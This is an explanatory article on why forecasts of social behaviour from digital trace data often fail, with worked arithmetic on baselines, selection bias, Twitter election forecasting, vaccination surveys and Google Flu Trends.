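# The limits of predicting social behaviour from large-scale digital data

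## What it means to predict social behaviour from digital data

Predicting social behaviour from digital data means using the records people leave in digital systems to estimate what individuals, crowds or whole populations are doing now or will do later. Researchers and companies have tried to predict elections, flu seasons, share prices, hit songs, protests and the course of individual lives. Some of these forecasts work well, but many do much worse than one would expect from the amount of data, because the data leave out people who matter, a platform changes its software, people copy one another, something happens that no database records, or people hear the forecast and act on it.

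### From court records to big data

The hope of predicting social behaviour from data is older than computers. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, noticed in the 1820s and 1830s that the French criminal courts dealt with nearly the same number of people every year. In his preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, he put the number at about 7,000 to 8,000 accused a year, most numerous between the ages of 21 and 25, and added that deaths in Paris were less regular. In the French original of 1835, he wrote of "an account paid with a terrifying regularity" (translated in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*). He reasoned that the same causes produce the same effects, so a country that changed its laws or its schooling could expect its crime figures to change too.

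Quetelet called this study "social physics". He wrote that it would never yield laws for isolated individuals, just as a mortality table does not give the date of one man's death. The French philosopher Auguste Comte independently used the same phrase for a general science of society before he coined the word "sociology". More recently, *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for the study of collective behaviour with models and digital records.

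By 2008 some of Quetelet's caution had gone. Anderson (2008), then editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that very large datasets made the old routine of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. He wrote that correlation was enough and that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." His examples were web search, translation, advertising and gene sequencing, none of which requires predicting how a society will behave. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, count the "end of theory" among the more extreme positions of its time. On their account, better techniques for working out what causes what did revolutionise methods, especially in econometrics, but judging theories by their predictions caught on less.

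Digital trace data are the records people leave by using digital systems, such as posts, searches, calls and purchases. A survey researcher chooses the respondents and the questions. Trace data cover whoever uses a service, and the company that runs it decides what to log, usually for billing, advertising or engineering. As Holme and Tsvetkova note, nobody gathers such data primarily for science, and the datasets are often far larger than those social scientists used to have. They also arrive quickly and record what people did, whereas surveys often rely on what people remember. But a large dataset may not measure what a researcher wants to study. A search for "flu" may come from a patient, a worried parent or a student doing homework, so a researcher who wants to count patients has to guess how many of the searches came from them.

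### Four distinctions

Whether anyone can predict social behaviour can't be answered without specifying the task, including whether it concerns the present or the future. A nowcast estimates a present quantity whose official figure is not yet published, such as this week's flu cases. This is useful to a hospital, but a good nowcast is not evidence of an ability to predict the future. A forecast estimates something that has not happened yet, and forecasting usually gets harder the further ahead it reaches.

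Predictions can also concern either a population or an individual. A health authority may need to know how many people will fall ill but not which ones, whereas a lender deciding on one loan needs to know whether that particular applicant will repay. Success in predicting totals carries over only partly to predicting individuals, for reasons explained later with some simple arithmetic.

Ordinary events are also much easier to predict than extreme ones. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time. Always guessing that location would therefore be right 70% of the time, without a model. The paper places at the other extreme events like the 2008 financial crisis, which many think nobody could have predicted in any meaningful way. A researcher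 who averages accuracy over ordinary days and crises can report a high score that comes almost entirely from the ordinary days.

The distinction that causes the most trouble in practice is between ex-ante prediction, which uses only what was known before the process began, and peeking, which means watching how the process starts and then predicting the rest. A cascade, for example, is the chain of reshares that starts from one post. Someone who waits until a post has a few hundred reshares will predict its final size far better than someone who sees only the post and its author. Both kinds of study are called "predicting cascades", but Hofman and colleagues point out that the two forecasters are answering different questions. The ex-ante forecaster is trying to find out what makes a post succeed, while the one who peeks is trying to spot early which posts will keep spreading.

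### An accurate forecast with no skill

Suppose a town has a protest on 5 days out of every 100. Anyone who knows that protests are rare there can predict "no protest" every day and be right 95% of the time. This simple rule is the baseline, which a forecast must beat to be useful. Skill is how much better a forecast does than the baseline, so a forecaster who always predicts "no protest" has no skill.

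A second forecaster announces a 5% chance every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time (and events given 70% about 70% of the time), but they are useless for deciding when to put extra police on the street.

A third forecaster reads local social media. Posts call for a march on 9 of the 100 days, and 4 of the 5 protests fall on those days. She gives a 44% chance of a protest on each of those nine days and about 1% on each of the other 91. If she must answer yes or no, she will say "no" every time, since 44% is less than half. She will then be right on 95 days, the same accuracy as the other two forecasters.

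R² can. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast) ÷ (sum of squared errors of always guessing the average)

If a protest day counts as 1 and a quiet day as 0, guessing the average (0.05) every day gives squared errors that total 4.75 over the hundred days. The social-media forecaster's squared errors total 3.21.

| Forecast | Accuracy as yes or no | Calibrated? | R² |
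|---|---|---|---|
| "No protest" every day | 95% | No | −0.05 |
| 5% every day | 95% | Yes | 0 |
| 44% on nine days, 1% on the rest | 95% | Yes | 0.32 |

R² can also mislead because it compares predictions with the long-run average, a very weak baseline for anything that changes slowly. Flu levels this week resemble last week's, so a flu model with an R² of 0.9 has no skill if predicting "same as last week" also reaches 0.9.

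How predictable social behaviour appears can depend on how researchers set up and score the prediction. Hofman and colleagues took all the posts on Twitter in February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites. They used a single model, which predicted the size of a post's cascade of reshares from how well the same user's earlier posts had done. They varied only the choices that any researcher has to make: whether to predict a size or a yes-or-no "success", where to draw the line for success, whether to drop unpopular posts, and which score to report. One defensible set of choices made the predictions look "extremely accurate", using a subset of the data and a score called AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Another used the whole dataset and R², the share of variation that the model explains, and left 60% of the variation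 unexplained.

Two papers that report very different success at predicting cascades may not disagree. Hofman and colleagues propose remedies drawn partly from machine learning, where competing teams use the same data, the same measure of success and a strong baseline, and an outsider evaluates the results. Where that is impossible, they want researchers to report several measures, disclose every choice they tried, and register their predictions in advance if they claim to have confirmed something. They also warn against testing many models on the same held-out data and reporting only the best, which can grossly overstate how well that model will do on new data.

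### Error that a better model removes, and error that it does not

When a forecast misses, the model may be poor, or the information may simply not settle the outcome. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two exactly. Write X for everything the forecaster knows about a case, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the forecast. Then

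expected (Y − f(X))² = expected variance of Y given X + expected (f(X) − average of Y given X)²

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes differ among cases that look identical in the data. No method can reduce it, because any method must give those cases the same forecast. The second term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, is the distance between that forecast and the true average outcome for those cases. Better models and more examples can reduce it.

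In the town example, suppose the only information is whether posts call for a march, and that 44% and 1% are the true rates. Then the third forecaster's remaining squared error of 3.21 is all irreducible. If the second forecaster had the same posts and ignored them, the difference between 4.75 and 3.21 was avoidable learning error.

The word "irreducible" can mislead, because the error is irreducible only for a given X. Somebody who knew which marches had a permit could split the nine days further and reduce the error. Adding more cases reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding more facts about each case can reduce irreducible error, but it also multiplies the kinds of case to learn about, so learning error may rise. Lundberg and colleagues worked with a survey that held 12,942 facts about each child. Even if each fact were a yes or no, the possible combinations would far outnumber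 all the people who have ever lived. The best of many models trained on that survey reached an R² of 0.19 for school grades six years later. That score alone does not show how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy that any method could reach with the given information. Hofman and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds to show why it matters. In "skill world", the quality of a song or a post decides its success, so anyone who could measure quality could predict success almost perfectly. "Luck world" produces the same pattern of a few hits and many failures, but quality hardly matters, and even a perfect forecaster does no better than guessing the average for everything. A forecaster stuck at an R² of 0.3 should keep working in skill world and stop in luck world, but outside some special cases nobody knows how to calculate which of them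 a given social system resembles.

### Steady totals, unpredictable people

Independent chance events can produce Quetelet's regularity without a hidden law that forces a fixed number of people into crime. If each of the n people in a city independently has a probability p of facing a criminal charge this year, the expected number of accused is np, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is √(np(1 − p)). With a million people and p = 0.75%, the expected number is 7,500 and the standard deviation is 86. In nineteen years out of twenty the total will fall between about 7,330 and 7,670, so an official who predicts 7,500 every year will almost always be close.

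Yet if these people all look alike in the data, the official cannot tell who the 7,500 will be. The best forecast for each person is a 0.75% probability, which is perfectly calibrated but has an R² of zero. The total is easier to predict because individual chance variation mostly cancels out in the sum, and what remains shrinks, relative to the total, in inverse proportion to the square root of the population.

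Quetelet's own figures varied more than independent coin flips would. If the number of heads averaged 7,500, it would almost never fall below 7,200 or rise above 7,800, but he reported a range of about 7,000 to 8,000. Either the causes shifted a little from year to year or the accused did not act independently.

The second possibility is the one that Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (1996), in *Crime and Social Interactions*, built into a model. Their citizens stand in a row. A share π of them make up their own minds, and everyone else copies the neighbour before them. Two people i places apart are certain to act alike if only copiers fill the stretch that links them, which has probability (1 − π)ⁱ, and otherwise their choices are unrelated. Adding this up over all distances multiplies the coin-flip variance by

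1 + 2(1 − π)/π = (2 − π)/π

If everyone decides alone, π is 1 and the factor is 1. If only one person in a hundred does, π is 0.01 and the factor is 199. Each person's chance of an accusation in the million-person city is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation of the yearly total is 86 in the first and about 1,200 in the second, where the total can easily fall anywhere between 5,100 and 9,900.

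Real crime rates vary far more than coin flips would. Across 658 American cities in 1985, Glaeser and colleagues found a variance about 1,314 times the coin-flip value for serious crime as a whole, and 10 times for murder. Much of that could reflect differences between cities. Controls for schooling, poverty, policing and other conditions, plus an estimate for unmeasured conditions, reduced the figures to about 755 and 4.5. The economists concede that the remainder may still mix imitation with unmeasured differences, and repeat offenders inflate it too, so the figure of 755 is not very reliable. The ranking of crimes is more persuasive, because theft showed strong signs of imitation and murder very few, both in different years and across New York's police precincts. For suicides, the same method gave a factor of almost exactly 1.

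The effect of copying along a row fades with distance, so it still averages out in a big enough city. Averaging fails when everybody responds to the same thing, such as a bestseller list or a trending page. If the choices of any two of the million people, however far apart, have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 2,700. A larger population no longer helps, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to it.

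This is the simplest form of social complexity, in which collective outcomes arise from many people influencing one another and cannot be worked out by studying each person separately. Knowing every citizen's tastes, for example, would not be enough to predict which song becomes popular. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places such systems between a clock, whose parts interact in simple and predictable ways, and a throw of the dice.

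Reflexivity is a separate difficulty. A forecast is reflexive if the outcome changes when people learn of the forecast or act on it. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another one, and the road may stay clear, whereas announcing a storm does not change its path. A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction, and there are mathematical results on when a published number can still come true, but the data behind the forecast came from people who had not yet heard it.

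## Who is missing from the data: forecasting elections from social media

Elections are a good test of forecasting because anyone can compare a forecast with the official count. Political posts come only from people who use the platform and choose to write about politics there, and since 2010 researchers have argued over whether such posts can still be used to predict election results accurately.

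### Counting tweets in Germany

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) studied the German federal election of 27 September 2009. They gathered 104,003 tweets from between 13 August and 19 September that named a party in the German parliament or one of its prominent politicians. They treated each party's share of party mentions as a forecast of its share of the vote. The forecasts for six parties missed by an average of 1.65 percentage points and ranked the parties in the correct order. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that the predictive power of a simple count "comes close to traditional election polls".

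Tumasjan and colleagues knew that Twitter users did not represent the German electorate. They found that 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages, and were surprised that these heavy users had not skewed the result. They suggested that the large number of participants may have made the messages as a whole more representative.

### Where the bias gets in

Most later studies followed a similar procedure. In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) examined what could go wrong at each step.

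Researchers first collect posts from whichever platform allows it. In 2009 about 11% of Americans used Twitter, and most of them were young. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) note in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that Twitter dominated social media research largely because its data were easy to get, and that platforms have since restricted access, charged for it or ended it. Public posts also leave out private messages and people who read without posting. Kertész and colleagues list convenience samples and dependence on platforms among the limitations of their field.

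The choice of keywords and dates also limits whose posts are collected. A search for party names misses people who complain about rents or schools without naming a party, as well as replies that don't repeat the name. The forecast can assign votes only to parties covered by the keywords.

The next step is to filter the posts to keep only those from likely voters, remove spam and propaganda, and correct for the age or background of the users. Few of the early studies did much of this. Gayo-Avello found two that used location to exclude people outside the country or county, two that tried to correct the mix of users, and none that removed spam or propaganda. A location filter also excludes every voter who does not reveal a location.

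Most studies scored sentiment with lists of positive and negative words. These lists misread many tweets, but some researchers expected the mistakes to cancel out over a large number of messages. That happens only if the mistakes are equally common for every candidate. Gayo-Avello checked this with Twitter users who had publicly declared their vote on the day of the 2008 US presidential election. The word list was right about 88.8% of the users it classified as Obama voters, but only 17.7% of those it classified as McCain voters.

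The scores then have to become vote shares. Tumasjan and colleagues let every mention count as support, so an insult was worth as much as an endorsement. For races between two candidates, Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, used a formula that credits a candidate with attacks on the opponent:

share of A = (positive tweets about A + negative tweets about B) ÷ (all positive and negative tweets about A and B)

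This method counts a person who dislikes B as a voter for A, although that person may not vote at all, and it counts fifty tweets from one person as fifty votes.

Finally, the researcher compares the forecast with the result. The result is usually already known, so a disappointed researcher can go back and try other keywords, dates or word lists. Gayo-Avello found that every study in his analysis had appeared after the election it was meant to predict.

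### Why the Pirate Party won

The German result depended heavily on two of these choices. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, collected their own tweets from the same campaign. For the same six parties and dates, their average error was 1.51 points, lower than in the original study, so the finding was not due to how Tumasjan and colleagues had downloaded their data.

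Then they added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which was small but had a devoted following online. It received 34.8% of the mentions, more than any other party, so by the logic of the original paper it would have led the next government. It won 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven parties, and the average error rose to more than 9 percentage points.

Tumasjan and colleagues could answer that everyone knew the Pirates had no chance of entering parliament. Jungherr and colleagues reply that people knew this largely from opinion polls. A method that needs polls to decide which parties to count isn't independent of them, and it would fail if a new party surprised the pollsters.

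The choice of dates affected the error less, but still enough to undermine the comparison with polls. The original study stopped counting tweets eight days before the vote and gave no reason. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the count to election day, the error rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points, although one would expect tweets written closer to the vote to predict it better. When they used only 17 to 19 September, the error was 3.34 points. Gayo-Avello reports that Tumasjan and colleagues later described tweets as a complement to polls and no longer as a possible replacement.

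### Other elections and a simple baseline

Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj tested tweet counting and sentiment scoring on six contested US Senate races in 2010. Each method was right about the winner in three of the six races, no better than chance. The average error was 17.1 points for counting and 7.6 for sentiment, compared with 2 to 3 points for professional polls. In Kentucky, counting tweets gave the Democrat 4.7% of the vote. He received 44.3%, but the prediction still counted as correct because he lost. Sitting senators ran in three of the six races and won all three, and about 85% of incumbents won nationwide that year, so always predicting an incumbent win would have been much more accurate in races that had an incumbent.

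One of the six races, a special election in Massachusetts, also shows how easily a forecast made after the event can look accurate because it includes tweets sent after the polls closed. In the six days before the vote, 53.9% of the tweets named the Democrat, Martha Coakley, who lost. In the ten hours after the polls closed, 70% named the winner, Scott Brown. Over the whole collection, Brown had 53.3% of the tweets, very close to his 52.4% of the two-candidate vote.

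Gayo-Avello later compared the published results with a baseline that assumed each party or candidate's side would get the same share of the vote as at the previous election. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Election | Same as last time | Counting tweets | Scoring sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| German parliament, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | not tested |
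| US Senate races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Irish parliament, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore parliament, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | not tested |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Counting beat the baseline in three elections and lost in three. Sentiment analysis did better, but in Ireland and the Netherlands the researchers had used opinion polls to build or correct the method. Even this mixed record probably overstates how well Twitter predicts elections, since researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. In another survey, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), Gayo-Avello complained that many papers cited only the studies in which predictions from Twitter had succeeded.

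Some later papers remained optimistic about forecasting elections from social media. *Can LLMs Help Predict Elections?* (2024), a study of India, reviewed the earlier literature and called social media data "a powerful tool for predicting election results". *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) reports that retweeting patterns correspond to how US states voted in the 2020 presidential election, and proposes them as a complement to polls. But the paper appeared six years after that election, and the baseline is hard to beat, since predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2016 would have been right in 45 of 50 states. *GA-S³* (2025), which simulated groups of voters instead of collecting their posts, gave Donald Trump 309 electoral votes in 2024, close to the actual 312. However, it came out seven months after the vote and wrongly listed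 Minnesota and New Jersey among the states he won.

Hofman and colleagues recommend registering predictions in advance. For an election forecast, that would mean fixing the parties, keywords, dates and formula before the vote. Testing the method would take a series of elections, since one success could easily be due to chance.

### How much a large sample is worth

Even if a researcher could tell from posts how every person in the data would vote, the election forecast could still be wrong, and more data might hardly help. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how the error depends on who is in the data.

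Take a population of N people, of whom n are in the data. Let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for each supporter of a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. If all averages run over the whole population, the candidate's share in the data is the average of RG divided by the average of R. The true share is the average of G. Subtracting one from the other gives

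error = (average of RG − average of R × average of G) ÷ average of R

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The average of R is n/N and its standard deviation is √(n(N − n))/N. Dividing the second by the first leaves √((N − n)/n), so

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of G, a measure of how divided the population is. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it, provided that the recorded answers are true.

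Consider a country with 100 million voters, evenly split, so that σ is 0.5. A platform provides the voting intentions of 5 million of them, and the correlation between being in the data and supporting the candidate is 0.005. The error is

0.005 × √(95 million ÷ 5 million) × 0.5 = 0.0109

or about 1.1 percentage points. A simple random sample has a typical error of σ/√n, which comes to 1.1 points when n is about 2,100. The 5 million voters are therefore worth no more than 2,100 people picked at random.

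In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that the data include 5.11% of the candidate's supporters and 4.89% of everybody else, a difference that nobody would notice by looking at the platform. The usual margin of error for 5 million people is 0.04 points, so a researcher who trusted it would report 51.09% with that margin and be wrong by 25 times as much. Doubling the data to 10 million people at the same correlation would reduce the error only to 0.75 points.

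Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation tiny, typically around 1/√N, or 0.0001 in a country of this size. When people select themselves, nothing keeps it that small. The size of the country barely matters for random samples, but for self-selected data with a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population.

Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation between intending to vote for Trump and reporting a voting intention in the survey. It was about −0.005, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part or to say how they would vote. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of 400.

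Counting tweets makes the problem worse because it gives heavy users more weight. In the German data, 4% of the users wrote over 40% of the messages. By the standard formula for unequal weights, this reduces the effective sample size to less than a quarter of the number of users, even if heavy users support the same parties as everyone else.

Researchers must already know the true answer to calculate ρ in Meng's formula, so they can use the formula to explain an error after an election but can't use it by itself to correct a forecast beforehand.

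### Very large surveys that overstated vaccination

For most survey questions, nobody knows the true answer for the whole population, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted COVID-19 vaccine doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used the CDC's count to check three online surveys of American adults. The survey by Facebook and the Delphi research group received about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 in each round, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000.

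By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate of the share of adults with a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine was 17 percentage points too high, the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high, and the Axios-Ipsos poll's was off by 4.2 points. The Axios-Ipsos poll was small, but its margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and did not come close to including the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

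The Facebook survey's stated purpose was to compare places and track changes over time. A constant bias would cancel out of such comparisons, but the bias was not constant. Both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March 2021 their rankings of the states barely agreed with the CDC's, although the agreement was much better by May.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports the same pattern in India. It compares two surveys from the summer of 2021, with typical sample sizes of 25,000 and 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, and the larger one was further from the official figure. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC figure. The Axios-Ipsos poll differed in its recruitment. Ipsos invited people by post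 from a list of addresses and lent tablets and internet access to those who had none.

### Accounts with no voter behind them

Meng's formula assumes that everyone in the data belongs to the population. Fake accounts violate this assumption and add a separate error. If a share b of the accounts are fake and all of them back a candidate with real support p, the candidate's share in the data rises by b(1 − p). In an even race, having 2% fake accounts adds one percentage point, about as much as the correlation of 0.005 in the example above. If the researcher counts posts instead of accounts, b becomes the share of posts that come from fake accounts, which their owner can increase by posting more.

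During the Massachusetts campaign of 2010, propagandists sent a burst of tweets with misleading claims about Coakley. When Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj ran their word list over these tweets, it marked only 37% of them as negative. The rest did not count against her, and any marked as positive counted as support for her.

Language models make fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to find. A model can word each account's posts differently, so a filter that looks for repeated text will miss these accounts. Looking for signs of AI writing does not solve the problem, since a real voter may use a chatbot to polish a post. A forecaster needs to know whether each account represents one eligible voter, and the text of a post cannot establish that.

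Aggressive filtering of fake accounts can also introduce bias. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of one candidate's real supporters and 1% of the other's. In an even race, the first candidate's share drops from 50% to about 49%, the same error that would result if 2% of accounts were fake and all supported the opponent. Pollsters who write to a random selection of home addresses mostly avoid the need to filter out fake respondents, because only people who are sent a letter can take part.

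### How far reweighting helps

Surveys also miss people. In 2024 an average of 25 polls put Kamala Harris 1.6 points ahead of Trump, who won by 1.5. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's formula to the Cooperative Election Study, which had interviewed 60,000 Americans chosen to match the adult population. Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part. In the answers before weighting, the correlation between taking part and voting for Trump was −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout, not far from the −0.0045 of 2016. Across all respondents, the 4,222 people in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as 19 people chosen at random would have given, and the 88 people in Wyoming one about as accurate as 17 would have.

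Polling organisations reweight raw answers before publishing results, so that a respondent from an underrepresented group counts for more. This helps if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. For example, reweighting by education will not help much if people without a degree who distrust institutions refuse surveys and vote differently from others without a degree.

The effect of reweighting varies. Gayo-Avello matched about 2,500 Twitter users to public records to find their ages, then reweighted their tweets by how many people of each age had voted in 2004. The average error for the 2008 election fell from 13.10 to 11.61 points, still about twice the error of assuming the previous result would repeat. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by education, race, age and sex, and its estimate was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted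 one round of the more accurate Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, the main corrections they could identify in the Facebook survey. The poll's estimate was then 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high, so most of the difference between the surveys came from whom they had recruited.

Chooi tested a more ambitious correction, which takes the correlation from an earlier election and subtracts the error it implies. Using the 2016 correlation reduced the typical error in Trump's estimated share across the states in 2024 from 13 points to 5. The correction used only information available before the vote, but Chooi calculated it afterwards, using data from 2016 rather than the more recent 2020 election, and Trump was on the ballot in both 2016 and 2024. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future elections.

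Pollsters can infer very little from a poll without some assumption about the people who don't answer. Chooi cites a calculation by economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski in which a poll with a reported error of about 3% has an error of about 49% if non-respondents could hold any opinion. Polls are usually far more accurate than this worst case because pollsters know a good deal about the people they asked and can check their assumptions against past elections. Twitter profiles, by contrast, had no field for age or sex, so researchers who wanted to reweight their samples had to guess these traits.

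A compromise is to recruit people as a survey does and ask them for their digital records. The researcher then knows their age, education and past vote, and can see private activity that never appears in public posts. But the people who agree are still a self-selected group. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those did.

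## Chance correlations and changing platforms: forecasting flu and markets

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate, from Google searches, how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. It was a nowcast, available a week or two before the CDC's official figures. Google users are not a representative sample of the population, but Google fitted its model to the official figures, so a bias like the one in Meng's formula did little harm as long as it stayed constant.

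Flu Trends failed for two other reasons. The first was overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the data it was built on and does worse on new data. The second was drift, a change over time in the relation between searches and illness.

### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week. They compared the results with the CDC's weekly estimates of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness in nine regions. The fitting period, September 2003 to March 2007, included 128 weeks of flu season, or 1,152 data points across the nine regions.

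Their software tested every search term separately in every region. It fitted a model to three quarters of the weeks, checked it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this for each quarter. In total it fitted 450 million models, without using any knowledge of flu. The researchers then ranked the terms and combined the best ones. Accuracy was highest with the top 45 terms and dropped steeply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

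The final model had a single input:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(Q ÷ (1 − Q)) + error

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 terms. The constants β₀ and β₁ were the same for all regions. On 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause a false alarm.

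### Fifty million terms and four winters

Among 50 million search terms, some will match the flu figures by chance. The fewer independent observations there are, the closer the best chance match tends to be. If all the series were random numbers, the highest correlation among the 50 million would typically be about 0.16 for 1,152 independent observations, 0.46 for 128, and 0.9 for 20.

The 1,152 data points were far from independent. A bad week for flu usually follows another bad week, the regions have their epidemics at roughly the same time, and the data covered only four winters. A term could therefore score well just because people searched for it more often in winter. "High school basketball" was in the top 100, and 19 of the 55 terms ranked just below the chosen ones had nothing to do with flu. Requiring a term to fit all nine regions made such spurious matches less likely but did not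 prevent them.

All 45 chosen terms concerned illness, but not necessarily flu. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) later reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up 48% of the model's search volume, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, and antibiotics 12%. Searches containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. Many people look up bronchitis and strep throat in winter whether or not they have flu. The 42 test weeks could not reveal this problem because they covered another ordinary winter flu season.

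### The pandemic that Flu Trends missed

In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between Flu Trends and the official figures fell to 0.29 in the first wave (late March to early August), even after they left out the two weeks with the most intense news coverage.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the error. At the peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits in the CDC's network were for flu-like illness, but Flu Trends estimated 1.5%. Flu Trends detected about 3% of the wave's illness above the normal seasonal level. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

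Cook and colleagues rebuilt the estimates from one search at a time. Those based on "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures, but those based on symptoms of bronchitis or pneumonia were much too low. This would be expected if the model had relied on illnesses that usually accompany flu in winter. They also suggest other causes. People may search with different words in summer, and in the first weeks of the pandemic more people with mild symptoms went to the doctor, which raised the official figure.

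Some later accounts get the direction of this error wrong. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of the digital social research textbook Bit by Bit, states that Flu Trends dramatically overestimated flu in 2009 because frightened people searched more. But the two studies it cites, one by Cook and colleagues and the other by Olson and colleagues, both found an underestimate.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 terms, only 11 of them from the old list. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, but Google had fitted it to that wave. It also did well in the autumn, when it put the peak at 7.1% of doctor visits and the official figure was 7.7%.

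### Two years of overestimates

From August 2011 to September 2013, the new model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Olson and colleagues report that it estimated the peak of the 2012–13 season at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with an official figure of 6.1%. It also showed the epidemic starting eight weeks early and peaking three weeks late.

Yet the squared correlation with the official figures that season was 0.90. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their levels, so estimates that were exactly double the official figures every week would correlate perfectly with them. The high correlations that had made Flu Trends famous were therefore weak evidence that a hospital could rely on its numbers.

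*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* summarises a diagnosis that the same team published in *Science* in March 2014. The team blamed the errors partly on Google's decision not to use the CDC's earlier reports or the time of year. One week's error helped to predict the next, and the errors varied with the season, so standard statistical methods could have removed some of them.

The team also blamed changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". A person with a cough might then click on a suggestion about flu, which Flu Trends could count as a sign of flu. The team found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. This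 evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of terms and outsiders could not rerun the model.

Google's engineers suspected that news reports had prompted healthy people to search for flu. That may explain part of the error in the winter of 2012–13, when flu was in the news, but it does not explain well why the estimates were nearly always too high for two years.

### Telling overfitting from drift

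A forecaster can reduce overfitting before launch by using fewer search terms, simpler models and data from more flu seasons. These steps don't prevent drift, because the relation between searches and illness changes after launch. The forecaster can correct for drift by comparing the model's estimates with new official figures and refitting the model regularly.

A drop in accuracy after launch does not show whether overfitting or drift is responsible. Olson and colleagues found that the squared correlation between the original model's estimates and national figures fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 afterwards, while the second model's fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Overfitting alone should reduce accuracy as soon as a model is applied to new data, whereas drift usually makes a model worse the longer it is in use. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of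 influenza incidence*, found that the first two versions each got worse with time, which points to drift.

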